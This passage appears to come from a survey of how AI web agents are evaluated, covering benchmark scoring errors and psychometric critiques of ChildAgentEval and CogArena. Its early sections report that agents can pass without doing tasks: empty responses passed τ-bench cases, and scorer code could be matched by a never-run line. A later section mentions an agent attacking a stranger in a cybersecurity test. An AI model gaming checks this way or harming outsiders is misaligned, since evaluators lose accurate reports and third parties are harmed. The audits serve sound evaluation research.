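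An automatic judge may be wrong about many individual runs even when its total score is close to the human one. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, Operator's human and automatic scores differ by three points, but the judge could have made a larger number of errors, with wrong passes and wrong failures cancelling out in the total. A developer who used the judge to find and fix failures would then miss some of them and spend time on runs that had succeeded.

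### Agents that passed without doing the task

Zhu and colleagues built their checklist around two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found task-validity flaws in seven and outcome-validity flaws in seven.

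The clearest example is the airline part of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and the right result is an unchanged booking. Checking only the result doesn't distinguish an agent that knows the rules from one that does nothing, so an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o.

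Zhu and colleagues found that loose text matching in WebArena overstated agents' performance by 5.2%. Scoring errors also occur outside the browser. *Veritas* (2026) examined the scoring programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional computer tasks, and found that 27 accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. One program checked a statistical analysis by searching the agent's code for five patterns, and a single line that never runs could match all five.

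Among the faults in those programs, 91 made the scoring too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Part of the audit used a model that wrote trial answers to expose weaknesses. Ordinary agents may never produce such answers, so the audit doesn't show that a third of the published results are wrong. An agent trained against the same scorer would be more likely to produce such answers.

### Agents that failed after doing the task

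Wrongly recorded failures are common too. After human review, Dong and colleagues concluded that 23 of the 150 recorded failures (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the scorer marked it as failed. The other seven tasks were impossible. One was to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery.

| Benchmark | Wrong failures | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
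| WebArena | 5 of 23 | The scorer rejected acceptable answers |
| AssistantBench | 5 of 23 | Broken search engines and CAPTCHAs |
| OSWorld | 10 of 57 | The scorer missed other valid solutions |
| VisualWebArena | 3 of 23 | The scorer rejected acceptable results |
| WorkArena | 0 of 24 | None found |

WorkArena checks specific records in a business application, so its result is consistent with the idea that database checks are more reliable. But OSWorld also checks the final state of a computer, and its scorer made several mistakes. Such checks help only if the tester has thought of the other ways to complete the task. WorkArena's result also comes from 24 runs, so its true error rate could still be above 10%.

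Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on 165 WebArena tasks. In the best of four settings, the automatic scorer counted 51 successes and human review found 12 more, which raised the success rate from 30.9% to 38.2%. Across the four settings, human review raised the rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

The scoring errors also distorted a comparison between step limits. When the limit for one version of the agent rose from 15 to 25 steps, its recorded successes fell from 49 to 43. After review, the totals were 58 and 57. A developer who trusted the original scores might have concluded that extra steps harmed the agent, but the scorer had missed more successes at the 25-step limit.

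Both of these audits looked only at recorded failures, so they could raise scores but not lower them. They therefore don't show that WebArena is too strict overall. Its text matching is too lenient on some tasks and too strict on others. These errors may partly cancel out in a total score, but they need not affect every agent equally. For example, an agent that writes long answers will gain more points from loose matching, and one that adds a polite sentence to a number will lose more points from exact matching.

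WebArena Verified corrects the wording and answers of the original tasks and replaces the old checks with one for the agent's response and one for its network requests. That should remove many of these errors, but two papers that use its tasks may still not have comparable scores. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* uses the corrected tasks but keeps WebArena's older scoring for many of them, because its agent doesn't always send the requests that the new checks require. It also leaves out all 31 tasks that involve more than one site.

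### Whether interactive tests only exchange one set of problems for another

Interactive tests arguably have the same faults as static ones, in a new form. A faulty scoring program is much like a wrong answer key. Contamination remains a problem because, as Dong and colleagues point out, an agent with access to the web may find a benchmark's instructions or answers while it works. A few hundred tasks on 15 websites may represent the web as poorly as a set of competition problems represents mathematics. Testers also have to deal with expired tasks and blocked visits, which static tests don't have.

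Interaction doesn't make a score more accurate, and may well make it less accurate. If an agent is marked as failing 60% of its tasks and 15.3% of those verdicts are wrong, then about 9% of all verdicts are wrong, before counting any false passes. Experts who reviewed MMLU found faults in about 6.5% of the questions. The two rates come from different kinds of audit, but they give no reason to think that browser tests are scored more accurately. For measuring what a model knows, moving the questions into a browser would be worse than keeping them in a static benchmark.

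Static question-answer benchmarks don't provide comparable evidence about how an agent behaves, such as how often it treats a false "Saved" message as true. For claims about behavior, a browser test with a known error is more useful than a precise benchmark score that measures something else.

Testers can also reduce many of the new errors with little effort. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the problem in τ-bench within minutes. Reviewing a random sample of both passes and failures shows how often a test wrongly passes an agent and how often it wrongly fails one. None of the audits of web tests above provides both rates. Making a test both realistic and repeatable is harder. The faults in BreakingWeb and the pop-ups in *WebForge* make copied sites more like the real web, but only in ways that their designers thought of.

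### Keeping test agents away from real people

Live tests also risk affecting people outside the test. An agent that buys a ticket spends money and may take the last seat, and a message it sends reaches a real inbox. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues give this risk as one reason for building copies of 11 popular websites, where agents can make payments and change bookings without affecting anyone. In the AISI cybersecurity test, an agent with open internet access tried to attack a stranger.

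Awadallah and colleagues collect training data on live sites, where their agent can ask a simulated user for missing information. Before the simulated user replies, another model checks whether the answer could help the agent create an account, complete a purchase, post publicly or send a message. If so, the software stops the run and discards it.

Scoring rules can create risks too. An earlier version of WebTailBench, another test by the same group, penalised agents that stopped at a form for customer details, even when they would have had to invent a name and address to continue. Awadallah and colleagues changed the rule, so stopping there now counts as a success.

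Isolation also makes scores more trustworthy. An agent without access to the open web can't look up the benchmark's answers. Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes resetting the site between runs, which prevents an order placed in one run from counting as a success in the next.

Copied sites lose some realism where mistakes matter most. Garg and colleagues log the agent in beforehand and leave out CAPTCHAs, and WebPageBench has no real payment system. An agent that buys a train ticket on such a site has shown that it can choose the right train and complete the forms, but a real railway's site might still block it at the login page or reject its payment as suspected fraud.

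## Two sets of psychological tests rebuilt for browser agents

A program can check a database to see whether an agent bought the right train ticket, but testers have to infer how good its memory or reasoning is from tasks designed to require those abilities. Two projects from 2026 moved some of psychologists' many such tasks into the browser. ChildAgentEval adapts an intelligence test for children, and CogArena adapts ten experiments that people normally complete online. Unlike most tests, ChildAgentEval measures whether an agent can perform like a child of a given age, and CogArena gives half of its marks for behaving the way people do.

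### An intelligence test on ten web pages

ChildAgentEval follows the fourth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-IV), which a psychologist gives to one child at a time. Shen and colleagues kept the scale's structure but wrote their own tasks because the real items are protected. Child psychologists reviewed the design, the age levels and the scoring.

| Ability group | Subtests | What the test taker does |
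|---|---|---|
| Verbal knowledge and reasoning | Similarities, Vocabulary, Comprehension | Says how two things are alike, defines words, explains everyday rules |
| Visual and abstract reasoning | Block Design, Picture Concepts, Matrix Reasoning | Copies a pattern, picks pictures that belong together, completes a pattern |
| Working memory | Digit Span, Letter-Number Sequencing | Repeats digits, sorts a mixed list of letters and numbers |
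| Processing speed | Coding, Symbol Search | Matches or finds symbols against the clock |

The software marks most answers automatically. For open answers, such as definitions, GPT-5.4 suggested a mark of 0, 1 or 2, but the final marks came from two human raters, who marked each answer independently, and a third who settled disagreements. The raters didn't know which model had written an answer or what age it was imitating. A rater who knew that an agent was supposed to be seven might expect a childish answer and mark it down.

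### Acting a stated age

Shen and colleagues want agents to match a child's level for tutoring, where an explanation of fractions in adult terms may confuse the child. But a good tutor has to understand a seven-year-old's limits without sharing them, and a seven-year-old's memory would make it worse at teaching. Matching a child's level seems more useful for creating simulated pupils, on which developers could test a tutor before any child uses it.

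The agents took the tests under two conditions. In the baseline condition, the prompt named only an age. In the skill-guided condition, the agent received detailed limits for an age band, covering vocabulary, memory, depth of reasoning, reliance on appearances and the ability to see another person's point of view. To write these limits, the researchers measured features such as sentence length and vocabulary in collections of children's speech and writing. They then had GPT-5.4 turn the measurements and some samples into a description of what children in each band know, how they reason and what mistakes they make.

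The table gives each model's share of the available points at target ages 7, 10, 13 and 16, or in the corresponding age bands.

| Model | Age named in the prompt | Detailed age limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53, 0.49, 0.46, 0.52 | 0.41, 0.42, 0.49, 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37, 0.48, 0.44, 0.39 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.46, 0.47, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.45, 0.47, 0.48 |
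| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.31, 0.31, 0.28, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.33, 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32, 0.34, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.24, 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.28, 0.29, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.25, 0.27, 0.27 |

Naming an age had no consistent effect, and GPT-5.4 scored highest when assigned the age of seven. When the models were given detailed limits, no model's score fell from one age band to the next. Shen and colleagues count this as a success for the four commercial models but not for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma, whose weights are public. The commercial models improved more, gaining nine to thirteen percentage points between the youngest and oldest bands, compared with four or five for the other two.

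Each score comes from a single run. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, which makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't show how much the score depends on the exact wording of the prompt. In the baseline condition, GPT-5.4's score varied by seven points across the ages with no clear trend. That is not much less than the nine points it gained with detailed limits. The gain for any one model is therefore weak evidence, though it is unlikely that all six models' scores rose with age by chance.

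The rise mostly confirms that the limits have an effect. They loosen with age, so scores should go up even if the agent doesn't resemble a child at any age. The subtests are more informative. GPT-5.4 earned 93% of the Vocabulary points when told only that it was seven, and 47% with the limits for ages six to eight, so it evidently knew the words and held back under the limits. But its memory scores stayed at 97% to 100% with the limits for the same ages, although these were supposed to shorten its memory. Shen and colleagues describe software that restricts what the agent retains from page to page. GPT-5.4 could not have repeated the digits if that software had withheld them, so in its case the restriction must have been too weak or easy to get around. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Digit Span score did drop, to 47%.

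Some results look accidental. In the baseline condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Vocabulary score was 12% at age 7, 79% at 10, 75% at 13 and 24% at 16. The drop between 13 and 16 can't be due to forgetting, and the test's stopping rules may have cut some runs short. Repeated runs would have shown whether such jumps are common.

Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4's language became more complex as the target age rose. Their measure of complexity, which combines features such as answer length and the use of words like "because", rose from 0.09 to 0.38. This is weaker evidence that their method simulates how children develop than they claim. They call it compelling, but the limits directly control vocabulary and sentence structure, and the researchers didn't compare the answers with real children's answers to the same questions.

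### An index score of 180

To compare agents with children, Shen and colleagues converted their points into Wechsler scores. The conversion uses norms, which are tables based on how a large sample of children performed. A child's raw score on a subtest becomes a scaled score for that age, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The scaled scores in each ability group add up to an index score *S*, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Shen and colleagues report the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

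*z* = (*S* − 100)/15

An average child has a *z* of 0. For working memory, several models had a *z* of 5.33 at ages 7 and 10, which means an index score of

*S* = 100 + 15 × 5.33 ≈ 180

In the current fifth edition of the scale, index scores normally range from 45 to 155, according to Pearson's *WISC-V Interpretive Report*. A score of 180 is possible only with special tables for highly gifted children. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that goes up to 210 and mentions that similar tables for the fourth edition came out in 2008. On the bell curve, only one child in 20 million would have a full-scale IQ of 180 or more. Even among the 108 highly gifted children in the 2019 study, the highest working memory index was 162.

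Shen and colleagues refer to official norms but don't mention extended tables. They may still have used them, because perfect memory scores convert to 180 at ages 7 and 10, 171 at 13 and 167 at 16, and the ceiling of the extended tables also varies with age. Several models have the lowest processing speed score, a *z* of −3.67 or an index of 45, which is the minimum in the fifth edition. But ChildAgentEval is based on the fourth edition, and *Psychometric Properties* (Williams, Weiss and Rolfhus, 2003) gives 50 as the lowest possible processing speed index in that edition. Nobody else can check the conversion without knowing which tables the researchers used.

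A deeper problem, even with a correct conversion, is that no child in the norm sample took the web version. The WISC-IV norms come from 2,200 American children, 200 at each year of age from 6 to 16, who answered the official items in person. If a new item is easier than the one it replaces, the table gives a score that is too high. The norms are also meant for children who are new to the test. Williams and colleagues report that the average IQ of 243 children rose from 101.0 to 106.6 when they took the WISC-IV a second time, about a month later. The training data of language models probably includes many descriptions of tests like these.

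### What a child's norm means for an agent

Even if the items and the tables were right, the norms could still mislead, because an agent may get its score in a different way from a child. Remembering eight digits is hard for a seven-year-old, who has to hold them in mind. An agent whose software keeps earlier pages in its input can read the digits again, like a child who has written them down, and a psychologist would not use the usual table to score that child.

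Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. A simple model of a score on subtest *i* is

*Xᵢ* = *νᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

where *ξ* is the underlying ability, *λᵢ* is how strongly the score depends on it, *νᵢ* is the expected score when *ξ* is zero, and *εᵢ* is noise. If *νᵢ* or *λᵢ* differs between children and agents, the same score implies different abilities. For an agent that can reread the digits, *λᵢ* is close to zero, since it gets full marks whatever its memory is like. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, concludes that a model's test score can't be treated as equivalent to a person's until someone has tested for invariance. Shen and colleagues did not test for it.

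Combining the indexes makes the comparison worse. With the limits for ages 15 to 17, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a full-scale IQ of exactly 100, the average for that age. But its index scores were about 146 for verbal ability, 163 for working memory, 48 for visual and abstract reasoning, and 49 for processing speed. Psychologists are wary of interpreting a child's overall IQ when the indexes differ by more than about 23 points, and here they differ by 115. A full-scale IQ is useful for most children because those who score high on one index tend to score high on the others. This isn't true of these agents, so their full-scale IQ doesn't describe what they can do or how child-like they are.

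Full-scale IQ doesn't consistently support the detailed limits either. If the limits made agents act their target age, scores should move closer to 100. Averaged over the four ages, GPT-5.4's distance from 100 fell from 14 points to 8, and the two Gemini models' scores also moved closer. But scores for Gemma and the two Qwen models moved further away, and Qwen3.5-27B's distance rose from 8 points to 20.

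For *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), researchers gave older models parts of the Wechsler scale for adults and had clinical psychologists score the answers against human norms. They left out Block Design and the timed symbol tasks, so they did not calculate a processing speed index. That was a more cautious choice than in ChildAgentEval, which reports one although server delays affect it.

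### Children and models on the same questions

Researchers can also compare models with children without using borrowed norms. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave models six tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had completed in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The tasks cover mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, pattern completion, mental rotation, and reasoning about what other people believe. They are static multiple-choice questions with pictures, and the researchers changed some of the wording so that models could take them in one prompt.

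Because both groups answered the same questions, the researchers could check whether they found the same ones hard. The children's scores rest on a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the child's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *δ*:

*P*(correct) = e^(*θ* − *δ*) / (1 + e^(*θ* − *δ*))

In practice, the researchers' statistical model also allowed for guessing. It assumes that a question's difficulty is the same for everyone, whatever their ability. This assumption fails in a comparison between children and AI models. Within each task, the correlation between question difficulty for children and for AI models was mostly positive but small. For example, children did better at rotating flat shapes than solid ones, while the AI models did better with solid ones. A child and an AI model with the same total score could therefore have solved quite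 different questions, which is good evidence that a single scale of ability doesn't fit both.

Tan and colleagues also compared wrong answers. If *d*(*a*) is the share of children who chose answer *a*, and *m*(*a*) is the model's share over at least ten runs, the difference is

*D* = Σ *d*(*a*) · log[*d*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)]

A value of zero means the model chose each answer exactly as often as the children did. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about beliefs, the smallest models came closest to the less able children, who were often younger, while larger models came closest to the more able. This suggests that a weak model may sometimes imitate a young child better than a strong model told to hold back.

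But the measure is very sensitive to rare answers. Suppose 60% of children choose the right picture, 30% choose a tempting wrong one, and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that gets 60% right but spreads its errors evenly has a *D* of only about 0.15, even though it has missed the children's typical mistake. If a model never chooses one of the rare answers, that answer alone adds about 1.2 to *D*, because the researchers replace a share of zero with one in a trillion. A model that chooses an answer 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never choosing it in ten runs, so small differences in *D* mean little.

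This static test provides better evidence of whether models think like children than ChildAgentEval's interactive one, because it has real children's answers to the same questions. But it can't show how an agent would behave over a series of pages.

### Ten experiments and the patterns people show

CogArena compares agents with people in general instead of with an age group. Each experiment has 16 to 200 trials, and psychologists have long known how people tend to behave in it. Fernandez and colleagues specified 39 of these behavior patterns and tested for each one statistically. The table gives one pattern from each experiment, with the number of sessions that clearly showed it out of those with enough data to test it.

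| Experiment | What the participant does | A pattern people show | Sessions showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | Clicks tiles to earn points | Searches near tiles that paid well | 19 of 34 |
| Risky choice | Chooses between a safe and a risky option | Takes more risks as the expected gain rises | 16 of 23 |
| Repeated games | Plays two games with a programmed opponent | Cooperates after the opponent cooperates | 12 of 12 |
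| Memory for pairs | Learns 16 pairs and recalls them | Recalls the first pairs better than the middle ones | 2 of 30 |
| Picture recognition | Says which pictures appeared earlier | Tells old from new better than chance | 0 of 25 |
| Moving dots | Reports which way the dots move | Is more accurate when more dots move together | 5 of 24 |
| Phishing emails | Sorts genuine emails from fake ones | Tells them apart better than chance | 36 of 40 |
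| Foraging | Harvests a shrinking patch or moves to a new one | Stays longer when moving costs more | 0 of 32 |
| Tiny Alchemy | Combines elements to discover new ones | Makes discoveries more often than chance | 7 of 24 |
| Moral dilemmas | Chooses whom a vehicle should spare | Saves the larger group | 20 of 20 |

Four inexpensive models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-VL-235B, each took every experiment ten times, for a total of 400 sessions. All four used the Browser-Use harness.

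Each session receives three scores between 0 and 1. The completion score is the share of five checks that the session passes, such as whether the agent reached the end and completed at least 80% of the trials. The accuracy score compares the agent with people in earlier studies. For each measure, such as the proportion of correct answers, it is

Φ((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)

where *x* is the agent's result, *μ* and *σ* are the human mean and standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below that point. An agent that matches the average person gets 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation better gets about 0.84. The human-pattern score is a weighted average over the patterns, with 1 for a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, 0.5 for a non-significant effect in that direction, and 0 otherwise. Patterns without enough data don't count. In the total, as in the earlier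 calculation for the moving dots, completion counts for 15%, accuracy for 35% and human patterns for 50%.

Two experiments, one on risky choice and one on moral dilemmas, have no accuracy score because they measure preferences rather than ability.

### An agent that presses random keys

Fernandez and colleagues also ran a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. Its scores show how well a participant with no ability would do. ChildAgentEval has no such baseline, so we don't know how many of its points an agent could earn by clicking at random.

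The script finished all of its 100 sessions, while the four models together passed every completion check in only 167 of their 400 sessions, often because they stopped too early. Finishing an experiment is therefore poor evidence of ability, though it still earns points. Over all sessions, the script averaged 31.3 points, more than Qwen3-VL-235B's 26.4. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, 58.6.

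For human patterns, the models averaged 0.490 and the script 0.184. The models' average covers only the 276 sessions with enough data to test at least half of the patterns by weight. Over all 400 sessions, counting a zero wherever nothing could be tested, it falls to 0.365. That is still about twice the script's score, so the models did show some human patterns.

Only about 4% of the script's tests were full passes, so most of its 0.184 score must come from half marks for small effects that happened to go in the right direction. The models' scores also include such half marks. Fernandez and colleagues instead attribute the script's score to the few tests that come out significant by luck. When they tried three other marking rules, including finer grades, the gap between the models and the script hardly changed, so the gap is more reliable than either score alone.

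The repeated sessions show that running an agent only once is risky. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the model scored zero for human patterns in some sessions and above zero in others. Kimi K2.5 averaged 63.2 on risky choice with a standard deviation of 24.8, so a single session could have made it look almost perfect or no better than the script. Some of this variation may arise because CogArena generates new material for each session, while ChildAgentEval uses a fixed procedure. Still, these results are a good reason to distrust differences of a few points between single runs in ChildAgentEval.

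### Abilities and preferences

Matching a human pattern isn't always desirable, so Fernandez and colleagues separated the 33 patterns that good performance would also produce from the six that reflect preferences or departures from the best strategy.

Foraging is an example of an ability. A forager who wants the most food should leave a patch when it yields less than the average for the whole environment. Longer journeys between patches lower that average, so the forager should stay longer in each one. The agents stayed in 96% of their decisions, however long the journey was, and every model scored below the random script. In the moral dilemmas, there is no agreed standard for whether to save the young before the old, so an agent that doesn't share the usual human preference hasn't failed.

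The models showed 31% of the ability patterns that could be tested and 66% of the preferences. A high score for human patterns can come largely from sharing people's preferences, so Fernandez and colleagues rightly say that claims about ability should be based on the 31%. The result also means that researchers who want to keep AI agents out of online surveys can't detect them by asking about common preferences.

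Neither percentage is precise. Nearly all the evidence on preferences comes from the moral dilemmas and one measure of risky choice. The ability figure includes the moving dots, which the models saw only as still pictures, so it probably understates what they can do. It also includes some patterns that a capable agent might not show. In the phishing experiment, participants judge ten emails, practise on 40 with feedback and then judge ten more, according to CogArena's *Try It Yourself*. None of the 22 sessions with enough data showed a reliable improvement. But the models were already good at spotting phishing, and an agent that gets nine out of ten right at the start can improve its score by only one.

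Some experiments also have too few trials. Fernandez and colleagues calculate that detecting the usual human preference for sparing people who obey the law would take about 50 trials. CogArena has six, so failing to find the preference there is almost no evidence that the agent lacks it.

### One run of a stronger model

The four models were cheap, so Fernandez and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol once on each experiment to see whether a stronger model would do better. It averaged 73.3 points, compared with 52.9 for the four models in sessions with enough data. It scored 0.656 for human patterns.

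GPT-5.6 Sol improved most where the four cheap models had done worst. On picture recognition, it showed every pattern. On foraging, its score for human patterns was 0.636, against 0.166 for the others. The earlier failures probably came from using cheap models, not from a general limit of browser agents. However, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the best of the four on only four of the ten experiments, and on Tiny Alchemy it did worse than their average. The other models varied so much from one session to the next that no single result for GPT-5.6 Sol is reliable.

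### Human scores from other experiments

As with ChildAgentEval, no human participants have completed CogArena's versions of the experiments. However, CogArena's human data match its tasks more closely than ChildAgentEval's do. Of the 31 accuracy measures, 24 use data that the original researchers released from people who did much the same experiment. The other seven use estimates or targets.

Picture recognition shows what can go wrong with an estimate. In the original study, people saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before, and in one condition they were right 87.6% of the time. In CogArena, the participant sees one picture at a time and says whether it is old or new. A standard formula from signal detection theory converts one task into the other. It first calculates *d*′, which is how well a person can tell old pictures from new:

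*d*′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.876) ≈ 1.63

share of old pictures recognised = Φ(*d*′/2) ≈ 0.79

By this calculation, an average person would recognise about 79% of the old pictures and mistake 21% of the new ones for old ones. But the original pictures were photographs, and CogArena uses computer-generated combinations of shape, colour, pattern and orientation. Fernandez and colleagues think the generated pictures are probably easier to tell apart than photographs. The opposite seems at least as likely, since a photograph of a teapot is easier to remember than one striped triangle among many similar shapes. If the generated pictures are harder, people would score below 79%, and the models' accuracy scores on this experiment are too low.

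This problem affects the human patterns less, because they depend only on the direction of an effect. People should stay longer in a patch when travel costs are higher, whether they are harvesting apples or points. CogArena can therefore support a claim such as "these agents don't adjust to travel costs in this harness", but not "these agents remember pictures worse than people do". ChildAgentEval's most reliable results are comparisons between its own conditions, such as GPT-5.4's drop in Vocabulary when it received detailed limits. Its IQ scores depend on the size of the human result being right, and the web version provides no evidence that it is.

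Testing people on the same pages would fix much of this. CogArena already lets human visitors try its experiments, and Fernandez and colleagues say recruiting participants is their first priority for the next release. ChildAgentEval would need children of every target age, but even a few dozen seven-year-olds would show whether the web tasks are about as hard as the official ones. Their wrong answers would be just as useful, because an agent that imitates a seven-year-old should make the same mistakes, and an IQ score doesn't measure whether it does.

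## How start points, reversal rules and discontinuation rules work

On most subtests of a Wechsler intelligence test, the examiner starts a ten-year-old partway through, goes back to easier items if the child struggles, and stops after a set number of failures. ChildAgentEval applies the same rules to AI agents. These rules make a score harder to interpret, because it includes points for some items the child never saw and zeros for others the child might have passed.

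### Why examiners leave items out

Testing one child at a time is slow. A session with the Wechsler scale for children can last up to 120 minutes, according to *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests* (Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken, 2025). A child who faces a run of impossible questions may also tire, become discouraged or start guessing. Lucky guesses add points that have little to do with ability, so stopping at the right moment can make a score more accurate as well as save time.

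Start points save time by letting people skip the easiest items. The saving can be large for very able people, who fail so few items that the stopping rule hardly shortens their test. According to Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues*, special late start points in the newest adult scale cut testing time for these people by about 25%.

Both shortcuts assume that the items run from easy to hard. In the ideal case, known as a Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item would also pass every easier one. Six items allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of right and wrong answers, but only seven fit a Guttman scale. A score of 3 could only come from three right answers followed by three wrong ones, so an examiner could stop at the first failure without losing information.

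People sometimes miss easy questions and know the answers to hard ones. Examiners therefore wait for several failures before they stop testing, and they usually require two correct answers before they give credit for the easier items they skipped.

### The procedure

With *k* as the number of failures that ends the subtest, the usual procedure is:

1. Give the item at the start point for the child's age, and then the next item.
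2. If the child gets full marks on both, credit all the earlier items.
3. If not, give the earlier items in reverse order until the child has full marks on two neighbouring items, or until there are none left. Credit everything below those two, then return to the first item not yet given.
4. Continue upwards until the child scores zero on *k* items in a row or the items run out.
5. Score any remaining items as zero.

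The raw score is then

raw score = *C* + Σ *xⱼ*

where *C* is the number of points for credited items and *xⱼ* is the number of points the child earned on item *j*.

On some subtests an answer can earn 0, 1 or 2 points. If an answer at the start point earns only 1 point, the examiner goes back to easier items, because the reversal rule requires full marks. Later in the subtest, a 1-point answer interrupts a run of failures, because the discontinuation rule counts only zeros. A program that records answers only as "right" or "wrong" can't apply both rules correctly.

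### A subtest with 12 items

Suppose a subtest has 12 one-point items, the child starts at item 4, and the examiner stops after three zeros in a row.

| Item | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Credited | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not given |

The child passes items 4 and 5, so gets 3 points for items 1 to 3. The test stops at item 10, after the third zero in a row. The raw score is 6, made up of 3 credited points and 3 earned points.

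If the examiner had treated the subtest as a perfect Guttman scale and stopped at the first failure, the child would have scored 5, because the examiner would never have reached item 7, which the child answered correctly. Waiting for three failures raised the score to 6. But if the child would also have answered item 11 correctly, a full test would have given 7, and the record form doesn't show the missing point.

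Crediting can cause the opposite error, because a child who would have failed item 2 still gets the point for it. This should be rarer, since the credited items are easier than the two the child has just passed. The child is also fairly unlikely to have passed those two by luck. On questions with four options, a child who guesses at random gets both right one time in 16.

### Going back to easier items

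Suppose another child fails items 4 and 5. The examiner goes back to item 3 and then item 2, and the child passes both. After these two consecutive passes, the examiner credits item 1 and resumes testing at item 6, with the child on three points so far. Without the reversal rule, the examiner would have had to either credit items 1 to 3 without good evidence or give the child no points for them.

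The procedure in this example also leaves open whether to count consecutive failures by item number or by order of presentation. If the child then fails item 6, items 4, 5 and 6 are three zeros in a row by number, but the child passed two other items between those failures. Suppose the child would go on to pass items 7 and 8 and fail 9, 10 and 11. Counting by item number ends the test at item 6 with a score of 3, while counting by order of presentation ends it at item 11 with a score of 5. An examiner can look up the rule in the manual, but a programmer has to choose one, and readers need to know which.

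### Different rules for different subtests

The number of failures that ends a subtest varies between tests, subtests and editions. The Psychological Corporation's 2002 record form for the *Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence*, a test for young children, has the instruction "Discontinue after 5 consecutive scores of 0" on two subtests, one about everyday rules and one made up of riddles. In the fifth edition of the *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (WISC-V), the examiner stops Block Design after two consecutive failures and Similarities after three, according to Chen and colleagues.

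Each Digit Span item consists of two strings of digits, and the adult record form *WAIS IV Digit Span Subtest IRB* (2021) specifies that the examiner stops when the person gets both wrong. Everyone starts the forward part at item 1, so there are no earlier items to credit and no need for a reversal. WKU's *WISC-V Observation Form*, a checklist for observing examiners, includes a reversal for seven of the ten subtests, all except Digit Span and the two timed symbol tasks.

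Some tests count failed blocks of items. In TROG-2, a test of grammar, each block has four items on one grammatical rule. A child who gets any of the four wrong fails the block, and five failed blocks in a row end the test. Failing a block for one error makes sense if knowing a rule means applying it every time.

Discontinuation rules also change between editions. The fourth edition of the Wechsler children's scale allowed more failures on Block Design before stopping than the third or fifth, and Pearson advertises "shorter discontinue rules" as an advantage of the fifth. "The Wechsler rule" is therefore ambiguous unless a tester names the edition and the subtest.

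### How soon bad luck ends a test

To see how easily a run of failures can occur by chance, suppose that a test taker fails every item with the same probability *q*, and that the answers are independent. Let *Eₖ* be the expected number of items up to and including the *k*th failure in a row. The test taker first needs *k* − 1 failures in a row, which takes *Eₖ₋₁* items on average, and then faces one more item. With probability *q* it is another failure and the test ends. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. So

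*Eₖ* = *Eₖ₋₁* + 1 + (1 − *q*)*Eₖ*

Starting from *E*₀ = 0, this gives

*Eₖ* = (1 − *qᵏ*) / [(1 − *q*)*qᵏ*]

The table shows the results for someone who fails half of the items.

| Failures in a row that end the test | Expected number of items | Chance of stopping within ten items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 86% |
| 3 | 14 | 51% |
| 4 | 30 | 25% |
| 5 | 62 | 11% |

If test takers can answer half of the items, a rule that ends the test after three consecutive failures would stop about half of them within ten items, even though they could answer half of the remaining ones. Each extra consecutive failure that the examiner allows roughly doubles the expected length of the test.

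A discontinuation rule that allows more failures in a row lets people collect more points by guessing. Someone who guesses at random among four options fails 75% of the time. On average, they take about 5.5 items to reach three failures in a row, collecting 1.4 points by luck, and 12.9 items to reach five, collecting 3.2 points.

### Why rising difficulty makes the rule safer

When items are ordered from easiest to hardest, runs of failures are unlikely at the start and likely near the end, where the examiner wants to stop. If the rule is to stop after three failures in a row, someone who fails 10% of items would need about 1,110 items on average to trigger it, while someone who fails 90% would need fewer than four.

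Suppose a person would average 5 points on each of two ten-item tests if the examiner gave every item. On the flat test, the chance of failing each item is 50%. On the rising test, it increases in equal steps from 5% on the first item to 95% on the last. A rule that stops the test after three failures in a row ends the flat test within ten items 51% of the time and the rising test 73% of the time. But it lowers the average score by 1.06 points on the flat test and only 0.21 on the rising test, where the stops come when few points are left to earn.

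The size of the difficulty steps between items also matters. *How Much Bias in answer till 3 wrong?* (Wolfe and Linacre, 2000) simulated test takers who worked through equally spaced items until they failed three in a row. The spacing was measured in logits, and each additional logit of difficulty multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.7. The first item was three logits below the test taker's ability, which gave them a 95% chance of passing it.

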